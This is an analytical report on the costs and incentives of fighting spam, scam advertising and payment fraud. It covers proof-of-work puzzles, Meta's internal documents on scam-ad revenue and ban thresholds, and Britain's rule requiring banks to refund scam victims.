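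For a company with its own mail staff, setting up authentication is a small fixed cost. A club or shop that sends a newsletter through several outside services may find it harder, and a mistake can send its mail to the junk folder. Forwarded messages can also fail the checks because they arrive from a server the original sender did not approve. The 65% figure does not account for any of these costs or failures.

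### Paying with computing time

Another proposal, proof of work, requires the sender's computer to solve a puzzle before the recipient's server accepts a message. In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. It tries different numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. This can take seconds or minutes of processor time, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly.

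Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put the cost of a spammer's own computer at about $1 a day, including electricity and the internet connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, a spammer had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover that cost, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds would remove the profit. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message and might do so again if puzzles made spam scarce. Allowing for that price and a modest wage, Laurie and Clayton set the limit at 2,000 messages a day, or one puzzle every 43 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, well under that limit, but the margin shrinks to a factor of eight if spammers buy machines that solve puzzles four times as fast as their victims' computers.

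Spammers with botnets, however, do not buy machines. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked computers and set a target of one spam message for every hundred legitimate ones. At 2004 volumes, that allows 250 million spam messages a day, or 250 for each hijacked machine. Holding each machine to that number requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per message. An ordinary user who sends 60 messages a day would then need almost six hours of computing. The spammer pays nothing extra, because the owners of the hijacked machines pay for the electricity.

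The scheme would also hurt some senders more than the average suggests. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British provider, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages. But many people turn on their computer shortly before they send mail, which leaves little time to do the computing in advance, and the daily limits work out to 83 or 11 messages an hour. The limit of 83 would have delayed 5% of senders, and the limit of 11 would have delayed 13%. Laurie and Clayton expected that some of the heavy senders ran mailing lists, which the scheme might exempt, but that it would also affect online businesses.

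Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed setting the puzzle only for messages that a filter already suspects. If the filter wrongly suspected 1% of legitimate mail, an average user would face a 346-second puzzle about once every two days, which is tolerable. But spam that gets past the filter would face no puzzle, so the puzzle would mostly apply to messages that the filter could have blocked. Its main benefit would be to let honest senders get wrongly suspected messages delivered.

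Charging real money would avoid the problem of free processor time, and some economists have proposed refundable deposits, which the recipient returns for welcome mail and keeps for spam. Rao and Reiley objected that deposits would reward account theft. If the deposit were one cent, a thief who got into an account that can send 1,000 messages could write to his own addresses and collect $10, about 80 times what an infected American computer sold for in 2010.

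Websites have recently revived proof-of-work to slow down scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. In March 2025 GNOME, a free-software project, found that only about 3% of roughly 84,000 requests to its site solved the puzzle. By August, Codeberg, which hosts programmers' code, reported that some AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. Many scrapers had probably failed at first because their software did not run the puzzle's code at all, a problem that somebody has to fix only once. The cost of the calculation can't explain the early success, because at a dollar a day for a computer, a one-second puzzle adds only about $12 to the cost of copying a million pages. A reader who waits one second loses time worth about 0.7 cents at $25 an hour, roughly 600 times the scraper's computing cost for the same page.

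### How strong the case for payment blocking is

Payment blocking was the measure attackers found hardest to avoid. Spammers who lost a host or a botnet could buy another within days, and they could have met a computing fee by running the calculations on hijacked computers. But the merchants they advertised needed a bank willing to take the risk of handling their payments, and with each new account they could lose more money that the bank had held back from their sales. Blocked merchants had to turn away customers, commit riskier fraud or close.

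There is good evidence that payment blocking could close counterfeit software businesses between late 2011 and mid-2012, but the evidence for drug sellers is weaker. It is harder to say whether the effect lasted. The trade in patent-infringing drugs had shrunk by 2019, but the leading spam-advertised goods also faced other problems, and no study separates the effect of the banks from that of better filters.

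Payment blocking also depends on customers who can shop elsewhere. Bitcoin did not work for the software sellers because few people would learn to use it for a cheap copy of a program. Ransomware victims do learn, because they have no other way to get their files back, and criminals who collect in cryptocurrency need no merchant account. Payment fraud falls in between, since the stolen money still has to pass through banks, and rules that make banks refund victims put pressure on those banks.

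## What large platforms spend and what they choose not to block

The banks that dropped spam-advertised merchants did so partly because a card network could fine them. Large platforms mostly decide for themselves how much abuse to stop, and they seldom publish what stopping it costs them. Yahoo Mail's figures show how cheap filtering can be for a very large operator. Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, show that it weighed the harm from scam advertising against the revenue the ads brought in.

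### Ten cents an account

Yahoo Mail spent about $55 million a year fighting spam for 500 million accounts, or roughly 10 cents per account. American firms that bought protection from outside suppliers paid an estimated $30 per user, according to Rao and Reiley, nearly 300 times as much. Some of the gap exists because the price firms pay includes the supplier's profit, and firms may also pay more for a filter that loses fewer real messages.

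Scale probably explains most of the gap, since the same $55 million would be $55 per account for a provider with a million users. A large provider also sees more of each spam campaign. If a few hundred of its users report a message, it can block the remaining copies for everyone else, while a provider with 10,000 users may receive too few copies to notice a pattern.

Yahoo refused 80% of its incoming mail based on the sender's address alone. Looking up an address in a list takes almost no computing, so Yahoo had to run its more computationally demanding checks on only the remaining 20%. But a good list requires data on a wide range of spam senders, which again favours the largest providers.

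The combined share of the three largest webmail providers rose from 55% to nearly 85% in six years. Rao and Reiley attribute part of this concentration to economies of scale in filtering, but free storage and other things also attracted users, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better filters. Digitopoly concluded from this argument that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google had gained from spam, so nobody should expect them to fight it harder than their users wanted.

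Webmail users wanted a lot of spam filtering. Rao and Reiley estimated that people would receive 100 times as much spam if firms stopped investing to fight it. Webmail providers earned nothing from spammers and would have lost users to rivals if they had let spam through.

### Four layers and an unexplained refusal

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe the four layers of Facebook's anti-spam system, which also run from general checks to detailed ones.

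| Layer | What it looks for | Typical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Actions performed by a program | Bots, scripts, browser extensions |
| Access | Accounts or permissions obtained dishonestly | Fake accounts, hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Behaviour unlike that of normal users | Spam, fake likes, bulk copying of pages |
| Application | Content that breaks a specific rule | Hate speech, nudity, terrorism |

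The first three layers can work without analyzing what a post says. If they work well, the classifiers in the fourth layer mostly handle posts from real people who break a rule on a small scale. Academic researchers usually attack these classifiers directly, but a professional spammer has to get past the other three layers first.

A separate component then chooses the response. It may ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or do nothing for a while, and the same post can get different responses. A spammer therefore can't easily tell whether a change to their method helped.

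As a simplified example, suppose the attacker faces four layers and has ten possible disguises for each, only one of which works. If each refusal showed which layer had caught him, he could solve the layers one at a time in at most 40 attempts. Without that information, he might have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. If he lost an 8-cent account on every attempt, his maximum bill would rise from $3.20 to $800. Real attackers do better than this, because a refusal during sign-up clearly comes from a different check than the removal of a post a week later. Unexplained refusals also leave honest users unable to tell what they did wrong.

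Spammers who post for free bring Facebook little or no income. Advertisers pay for every ad, including the dishonest ones.

### Scam advertising on Meta's books

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these alone earned about $7 billion a year.

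Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Meta told Platformer, for *Meta has a scam problem*, only that fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue. The $16 billion also includes ads for illegal gambling and other banned products, so the $7 billion, about 4% of 2024 revenue, is the better estimate of what Meta earns from obvious scams.

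According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win ad auctions. A small advertiser could be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders accumulated more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

### One wrongful ban against 19 missed scammers

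A threshold implies a judgement about the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *B* be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, *S* the cost of leaving a scammer in place, and *p* the probability that a particular advertiser is a scammer. Banning is the better choice when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so *B* ÷ *S* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.95, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

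| Ban when the probability of fraud reaches | One wrongful ban counts as much as |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 missed scammer |
| 80% | 4 missed scammers |
| 90% | 9 missed scammers |
| 95% | 19 missed scammers |
| 99% | 99 missed scammers |

If the system accurately rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be scammers, 90 of them are scammers and 10 are honest. Banning all 100 would be right if a wrongful ban did up to nine times as much harm as a missed scammer, but Meta's rule banned none of them.

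The factor of 19 depends on two assumptions. One is that 95 out of 100 advertisers with a score of 95% really are scammers. If only 80 are, the factor is 4. The other is that advertisers below the threshold suffer no penalty. If the higher prices prevented half of the scammers' harm and did not harm honest advertisers, a ban would add only half as much protection, and the factor would be about 9.5. If the prices also did honest advertisers half the harm of a ban, the factor would still be 19.

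A high threshold can be reasonable. After a wrongful ban, an honest shop that finds its customers through Facebook could lose most of its sales in a week, and Meta could lose the shop's business for years. But an appeal can reverse the ban, while fraud victims seldom recover their money. PYMNTS's *Internal Meta Documents Spotlight Regulatory Void Around Fraudulent Social Media Ads* (2025) describes 95% as far above the level of proof most regulators need to act on behalf of consumers.

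The victims' losses also don't appear in Meta's accounts. A company that looked only at its advertising income would count a missed scammer as a gain, and would ban scammers only to protect its reputation or its other customers, or to comply with the law.

### What a higher price deters

Stone said tests of the higher auction prices, which Meta called "penalty bids", showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. The break-even rule suggests that penalty bids mainly drive out the less profitable frauds.

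Horwitz's experiment gives a rough idea of a scammer's costs. He set aside about $300 for ads that promised a 10% weekly return, ran them through agencies that charged $30 or less to set up an account, and received more than three dozen enquiries in four days, or about $8 of advertising per enquiry. A scammer who sold a useless $30 gadget to a third of the people who enquired would take in $10 per enquiry, and one who took $10,000 from one person in a hundred would take in $100 per enquiry.

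| | Income per enquiry | Result at $8 per enquiry | Result at $16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless gadget | $10 | +$2 | −$6 |
| Investment fraud | $100 | +$92 | +$84 |

Doubling the ad price stops the gadget seller but hardly affects the investment scammer, who does far more harm to each victim. Meta also earns more from each ad that scammer buys.

Meta also pointed to a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. Platformer questioned how much that was worth celebrating, because the company had failed to act on many valid reports. Users who see no result may stop reporting.

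### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Meta could expect about $3.5 billion from obvious scam ads in the same six months, so even a team that made no mistakes would have reached the limit after removing less than 4% of them by revenue. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

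Other plans partly support him. Meta aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall many times larger than 0.15%. Both figures can be true because blocking an ad costs Meta much less than the ad brings in. If Meta removes a scammer who would have paid $10 for an ad space, another bidder may buy it for $8, so Meta loses $2. Nobody outside Meta knows how large this loss usually is, but a complete clean-up would cost much less than the $16 billion.

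### Unable to block, or not paid to

A platform may leave a scam ad up because it can't distinguish scams from honest ads well enough to avoid blocking too many honest ones, or because it can identify the scam but would earn less by blocking it. The ad stays up in both cases, but several episodes help to separate the two causes.

The Chinese government bans Meta's platforms but lets companies advertise on them to foreigners. Advertisers in China spent $18.4 billion with Meta in 2024, about 19% of it on scams and other banned ads. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024, a fall worth about $1.8 billion a year in gross revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to increase their efforts worldwide.

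Meta also protected favoured sellers. It sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of them, Meta made a business decision to leave the ad up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Horwitz's ads ran through accounts of this kind. In an earlier test without an agency, Meta's systems shut down a flagged ad immediately.

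In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, with more than three-quarters of the spending coming from protected accounts. A colleague asked whether Meta would punish the agencies and was told no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million. Stone said those numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who once led Facebook's work against such advertisers, said a platform could measure each agency's violation rate and drop the worst agencies.

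Staff shortages are also partly a choice. By 2023, users were sending Meta about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Its next goal was to reject no more than 75%. If a reviewer needed five minutes per report and cost $25 an hour, reading 100,000 reports a week would cost about $11 million a year. Reviewers also have to read the invalid reports. With nine of those for every valid one, the annual cost would be about $108 million, or 0.07% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Real costs could be several times higher, since the reports arrive in many languages. Meta laid off staff in the same period, including everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone said it had since greatly expanded its anti-scam staff.

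Some failures came from the rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff decided that only 23% broke a written policy. A better classifier would not have helped with the rest unless Meta rewrote the policy, but vaguer rules would also catch more honest shops offering discounts.

### The price of knowing who the advertiser is

Checking every advertiser's identity would make it harder for banned scammers to return under a new name. Meta's staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of the company's revenue, because some advertisers would fail or refuse the check. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the lost revenue would be up to $7.9 billion a year, about as much as Meta earned from obvious scam ads. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver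 bullet" and that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue.

Google began moving toward verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has now checked more than 90% of them. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024 and Meta removed 134 million in most of 2025, but these counts are a weaker basis for comparison because a platform can remove more by trying harder or by attracting more scammers. Platformer notes that no platform publishes how common scams are on its service.

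Taiwan's regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed all its profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta's tests in places that required verification found an immediate drop of up to 29%. The government's figures cover a longer period and particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan also began scanning ads with its own AI system, so not all of the fall can be attributed to verification.

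Not all of those scams disappeared. Advertisers often select several countries at once, and when Taiwan's rules blocked an ad there, Meta's systems showed it more often in the others, so Meta recovered much of the revenue. A rule in one small market therefore costs a platform little, and the local figures overstate how much it protects people worldwide. Verification in every country would prevent this shift, which is one reason it would cost Meta more.

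### Regulators and courts

Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, according to its documents. A November 2024 document put revenue from the riskiest ads at $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than the likely cost of a settlement. According to the same document, the company's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

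Several American authorities have since sued. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California accused Meta of knowingly profiting from billions of scam ads (Wagner, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over them, according to its attorney general's office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Its complaint asks for penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, had already sued in April. Winters explains on the federation's site that Meta's motion to dismiss that case relies on its terms of service and on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what others post.

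Section 230 has protected platforms well in cases brought by victims. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two suits against Meta by victims of frauds involving Chinese penny stocks. In March, a federal judge in California dismissed one because Meta had only helped to spread ads that the scammers wrote. He let the other continue because Meta's AI tool had allegedly written some of the false text. In June he dismissed that one too, since federal securities law bars such state-law claims, and in July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Meta also defeated a case over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Google won dismissal of a suit over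 scam apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may amend their claim.

Meta could face a larger penalty under European law. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to assess and limit the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It wants Meta to take measures such as verifying advertisers, making reporting easier and giving human reviewers adequate training and resources. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. That is about ten times what Meta's staff expected, though regulators may impose much less.

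A single large fine penalizes a platform for past misses, but a charge for each missed scammer directly changes how sure the platform should be that an advertiser is a scammer before banning it. If a wrongful ban costs a platform 19 units and a missed scammer costs it 1, adding a charge of 4 units per missed scammer lowers the best threshold from 95% to about 79%, and a charge of 18 lowers it to 50%. At 50%, half of the advertisers banned right at the threshold would be honest. Taiwan's charge was high enough that Meta stopped relying on estimated probabilities and asked every advertiser for identification, which shifted part of the burden to honest advertisers.

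## Payment fraud: loss records and the shift of liability

Taiwan's fines made each unverified scam ad cost Meta money. Britain has similarly required its banks, since October 2024, to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money. Payment fraud leaves better records than most online crime, because banks log losses as they handle refunds. Banks record two kinds of theft separately. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, usually called a scam, the criminal persuades the account holder to make it.

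### Why most alerts are false

A bank's fraud system scores each payment for fraud risk before the money leaves. It compares the payment with the customer's usual amounts, payees, device and location, and looks for patterns from earlier frauds. Payments with low scores go through. If the score passes one threshold, the customer may see a warning or have to enter a code. If it passes a higher one, the bank may hold the payment while an employee calls the customer. The receiving bank can also check for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

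Fraud is so rare that even a good detection system stops more genuine payments than fraudulent ones. For example, a hypothetical system might catch 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flag 0.2% of genuine ones.

| Out of 1,000,000 payments | If 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent | If 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 80 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 1,998 | 2,000 |
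| False alarms per fraud caught | 2.5 | 25 |

The system is equally accurate in both columns, and only the amount of fraud differs. As with spam, scoring is cheap, so most of the running cost comes from alerts, and most alerts concern honest customers. If each alert takes £5 of staff time, catching one fraud costs about £17 at the higher fraud rate and £130 at the lower one. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, gives an average loss of £132 per remote purchase made with stolen card details. At the lower fraud rate, checking every alert by hand would therefore cost almost as much as it saved, although stopping one bad payment may also prevent others on the same card.

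Scams are closer to the second column. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that authorised push payment (APP) scams recently took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant bank transfer system. At the example's accuracy, a bank would hold up about £22 of honest payments for every £1 of scam it stopped. UK Finance publishes figures for losses, cases and prevented fraud, but not the number of genuine payments that banks held by mistake.

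### Britain's losses in 2025

| | Losses, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Cases | Change from 2024 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £703.4 million | −5% | 3.81 million | +11% | £184 |
| Scams | £576.4 million | +19% | 248,000 | +7% | £2,324 |
| Total | £1.28 billion | +4% | 4.06 million | +11% | £315 |

A case in these figures is one card or account, so a person who loses money from two cards counts twice. Losses include money that banks later recovered.

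Card fraud cases were 44% higher in 2025 than in 2018, but losses were 11% lower, so criminals now steal less per case. The bank still has to investigate each case, refund the customer and send a new card. In 2025, card fraud cases rose by 366,000 while losses hardly changed. If that work costs £20 per case, the extra cases cost banks about £7 million.

### What "prevented" counts

UK Finance says banks prevented a further £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or about 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal. The figure leaves out scams, and banks report it themselves. UK Finance defines prevented fraud only as fraud stopped without a loss.

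The value of prevented fraud may overstate what criminals would have taken. Suppose a thief tries to buy a £400 phone from five shops with the same card, which has £500 left on it. If the bank declines all five purchases and counts each one, it records £2,000 of prevented fraud, although the thief could have stolen only £400. He may also succeed with another card an hour later. The figure can also be too low, because a bank that cancels a card after the first attempt prevents later attempts that nobody counts.

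Cheques show how volatile the figures for prevented fraud can be. Cheque fraud cost only £4.1 million in 2025, but banks reported preventing another £107.4 million, twice as much as in 2024. That increase made up nearly a third of the year's rise in all prevented fraud, and a few forged cheques for very large sums could have caused it.

Losses as a share of spending are a better guide, because calculating them doesn't require an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Card fraud losses fell from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025.

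### Making banks refund scam victims

British banks already had to refund losses from unauthorised fraud. For scams, most large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of what their customers lost. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, not counting one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

The October 2024 rule made refunds of up to £85,000 per claim compulsory for individuals, very small businesses and charities. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five working days and can then recover half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who ignored warnings or otherwise took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes about poor-quality goods.

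Splitting refunds between the two banks gave receiving banks a reason to look for mule accounts, since they generally paid nothing before the rule. Liability can also greatly lower the threshold for holding a payment. Suppose holding a genuine payment costs a bank £20 and a missed scam takes £2,300 from the customer. A bank that refunds nothing has no financial reason to hold any payment. A bank liable for half the loss should hold a payment once the chance of a scam exceeds 1.7%, which means delaying up to 57 honest payments to stop one scam.

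Published refund rates vary widely because they measure different things.

| Refund rate | Share of which losses |
|---|---|
| 88% | Claims that firms accepted as falling under the rule, October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 65% | All scam payments within Britain over Faster Payments since the rule began (54% before it) |
| 61% | All scam losses that UK Finance recorded in 2025, including payments abroad |

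The first figure, worth £316 million, comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) dashboard (2026). The second, from Frontier Economics, is the best measure of change because it measures the periods before and after the rule in the same way. It does not show the large differences between firms, which refunded anywhere from 21% to 94%.

There is so far little evidence for the fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, according to the PSR, and Frontier Economics found little confirmed evidence of customers inventing scams. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, so it could not yet have changed most people's behaviour.

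### Did scams fall?

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule. Using records from firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments, Frontier found that average monthly scam losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance's figures seem to show the opposite, with scam losses over Faster Payments rising by 21% between 2023 and 2025.

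The two sources disagree mostly because they date scams differently. UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics recorded it when the victim sent the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule. Investment scam losses grew by £114 million between 2023 and 2025, more than the £81 million rise in losses over Faster Payments. To make its comparison consistent, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. It will not be clear whether investment scams, the largest category by value, have also fallen until more victims report them.

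It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Scam losses in the first half of 2024 were already 18% lower than a year before, according to Plenitude Consulting, so much of the fall may have come before the rule took effect. Firms had seen the final text in December 2023 and may have prepared early, but something else could also have caused the earlier drop.

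The best evidence that the rule worked is that the firms with most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to move back towards the average. But in interviews, one firm that had not previously refunded victims said its new liability was "the main driver behind the investment" in fraud controls. PSR attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, whereas the evaluation describes the rule as at least partly responsible.

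Refunds cost firms about the same total as before, since they refunded a larger share of a smaller sum. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million for detecting and preventing fraud. Dividing that rise by the £73 million fall in scam losses gives 60 to 77 pence of extra spending for each pound of losses avoided. This is closer to a marginal cost than the spam figures were, because it compares extra spending with the change in losses. But the spending estimate is scaled up from the answers of 17 firms, some of which would have spent part of the money anyway. Firms also had a reason to report high costs, because the regulator was reviewing the rule.

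### Who else should pay

Banks argue that they pay for crimes that start on other companies' systems. In UK Finance's data, 66% of scam cases in 2025 began online and 17% by telephone or text message. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute money and face enforceable duties to prevent fraud, and online marketplaces to verify their sellers. Meta's documents showed that platforms can earn money from scam advertising. A bank often sees the scam only when a customer who believes the scammer insists on paying. In one trial, a large platform detected 30% more fraudulent ads by using intelligence from the banks.

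The banks' case is weaker if liability is divided by the amount lost. Scams that began online accounted for only 32% of losses, because many were small purchases, and scams that began through telecoms accounted for 28%. Victims reported these origins themselves, and the share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025. A regulator would find it hard to charge a platform for a scam that nobody can trace to it. Banks also control the mule accounts that receive the money, and the improvement at the worst-performing firms suggests that many had neglected these accounts.

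The PSR scheduled a formal consultation for December 2026 on its policy. Its powers cover payment systems, so other regulators or Parliament would probably need to act to make platforms pay.

### Where victims usually bear the loss

American law requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a criminal made, but generally not those that the victim made after being deceived. This difference affects the loss records as well as the losses themselves. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion of investment fraud in 2025 and only $282 million of credit card and cheque fraud. In Britain, by contrast, card losses were more than twice investment scam losses. IC3's figures rely entirely on reported incidents, as CyberScoop notes, and Americans who get their money back from the bank have little reason to report the fraud to the FBI.

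Business email compromise, a form of invoice fraud, cost victims $1.3 billion in 2018 and $3 billion in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports losses of more than $17.7 billion from all online fraud, based on about 453,000 complaints. The average is about $39,000 per complaint, which suggests that many people with small losses never contact the FBI.

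Reported losses to investment fraud are about $25 per resident in the United States and about £3 in Britain. The American figure includes cryptocurrency payments that British banks record only in part, so the gap is not evidence that refunds reduce scams.

European figures allow a closer comparison. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank reported €4.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024 across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Bank transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, and users rather than payment firms bore a "substantial" share of the losses, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*. The nearest British equivalent, scams plus break-ins to bank accounts, rose by about 3% that year. Britain's voluntary code and banks' preparations for the new rule may have slowed the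 rise. But this comparison covers only one year, and PwC Legal notes that the division of losses varies between EU countries and types of payment.

### Five dollars for every dollar

Companies that sell fraud detection often quote a much larger cost. One of them, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, commissioned a survey of 507 fraud and risk executives in the United States and Canada. Its report, *Every Dollar Lost to Fraud Costs North America’s Financial Institutions $5* (2025), puts the cost to American financial firms at $5.75 for every dollar lost, up from $4.00 in 2021.

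An earlier edition counted the lost sum, where the firm was liable for it, plus fees, interest, fines, legal costs, staff time, investigations and recovery, according to Security Magazine. So the $5.75 probably includes the stolen dollar and $4.75 in other costs. The figure can also change from year to year because the definition changes. In the retail edition, LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis True Cost of Fraud Study* (2025), the American figure rose from $3.75 in 2022 to $4.61, but the 2025 study added new categories of cost, according to a note on the chart.

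More seriously, the multiplier can rise when a bank gets better at preventing fraud. If a bank loses $10 million to fraud and spends $30 million on investigators, fees and legal work, its multiplier is 4. If better detection halves the losses and the other costs stay the same, the multiplier rises to 7. A bank therefore can't use the multiplier to work out how much it would save by preventing one more dollar of fraud. In Britain, firms' other costs rose while scams fell.

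The survey does point to one cost that official statistics leave out. Among American lenders, 71% said fraud prevention had caused more customers to leave. That percentage doesn't show how many left, and executives may not know why they did.

### From stolen passwords to persuasion

UK Finance's figures for 2025 show that unauthorised losses fell and scam losses rose. This fits the explanation given when they were published by Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection to banks. He said that criminals had responded to better security by "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people". A longer series fits his explanation less well. The table splits scams into those that divert a payment meant for a genuine payee, for example when a criminal poses as the victim's bank or builder, and those in which the payee is a fraud from the start, such as a fake seller or investment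 fund.

| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 784 | 730 | 727 | 709 | 744 | 703 |
| Scams that divert a payment | 220 | 284 | 241 | 198 | 160 | 139 |
| Scams with a fraudulent payee | 201 | 299 | 245 | 262 | 324 | 437 |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses to fraudulent payees rose by £138 million, while losses from diverted payments fell by £145 million and unauthorised losses by only £27 million. Criminals therefore seem to have moved mainly from diverting payments to setting up fraudulent payees. Banks now check whether the payee's name matches the account, which exposes a criminal who claims to be the victim's solicitor but not a fake investment fund with an account in its own name. The result depends on the starting year, however. Since 2020, losses to fraudulent payees have grown by £237 million, more than the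 combined fall in the other two categories, so other causes must have contributed. Online shopping has grown, and criminals can now write convincing messages with AI.

Some of the shift is also hidden in the unauthorised figures. Banks now often send customers a one-time code to confirm a card payment, so stolen card details alone are less useful. Criminals respond by talking people into revealing the code. UK Finance still counts the resulting theft as unauthorised, because the criminal makes the payment. The EBA similarly found that, across Europe, strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but manipulation of payers is increasing.

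The refund rule may also have displaced some fraud. Scam losses on payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025 for personal accounts. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed criminals were moving at least some of their activity to uncovered payments. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the regulator settled the rule.

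The estimated benefit of the rule depends partly on how payments abroad are counted. Subtracting firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the £39 million rise in payments abroad, assuming the rule had caused all of it. This gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have grown without it.

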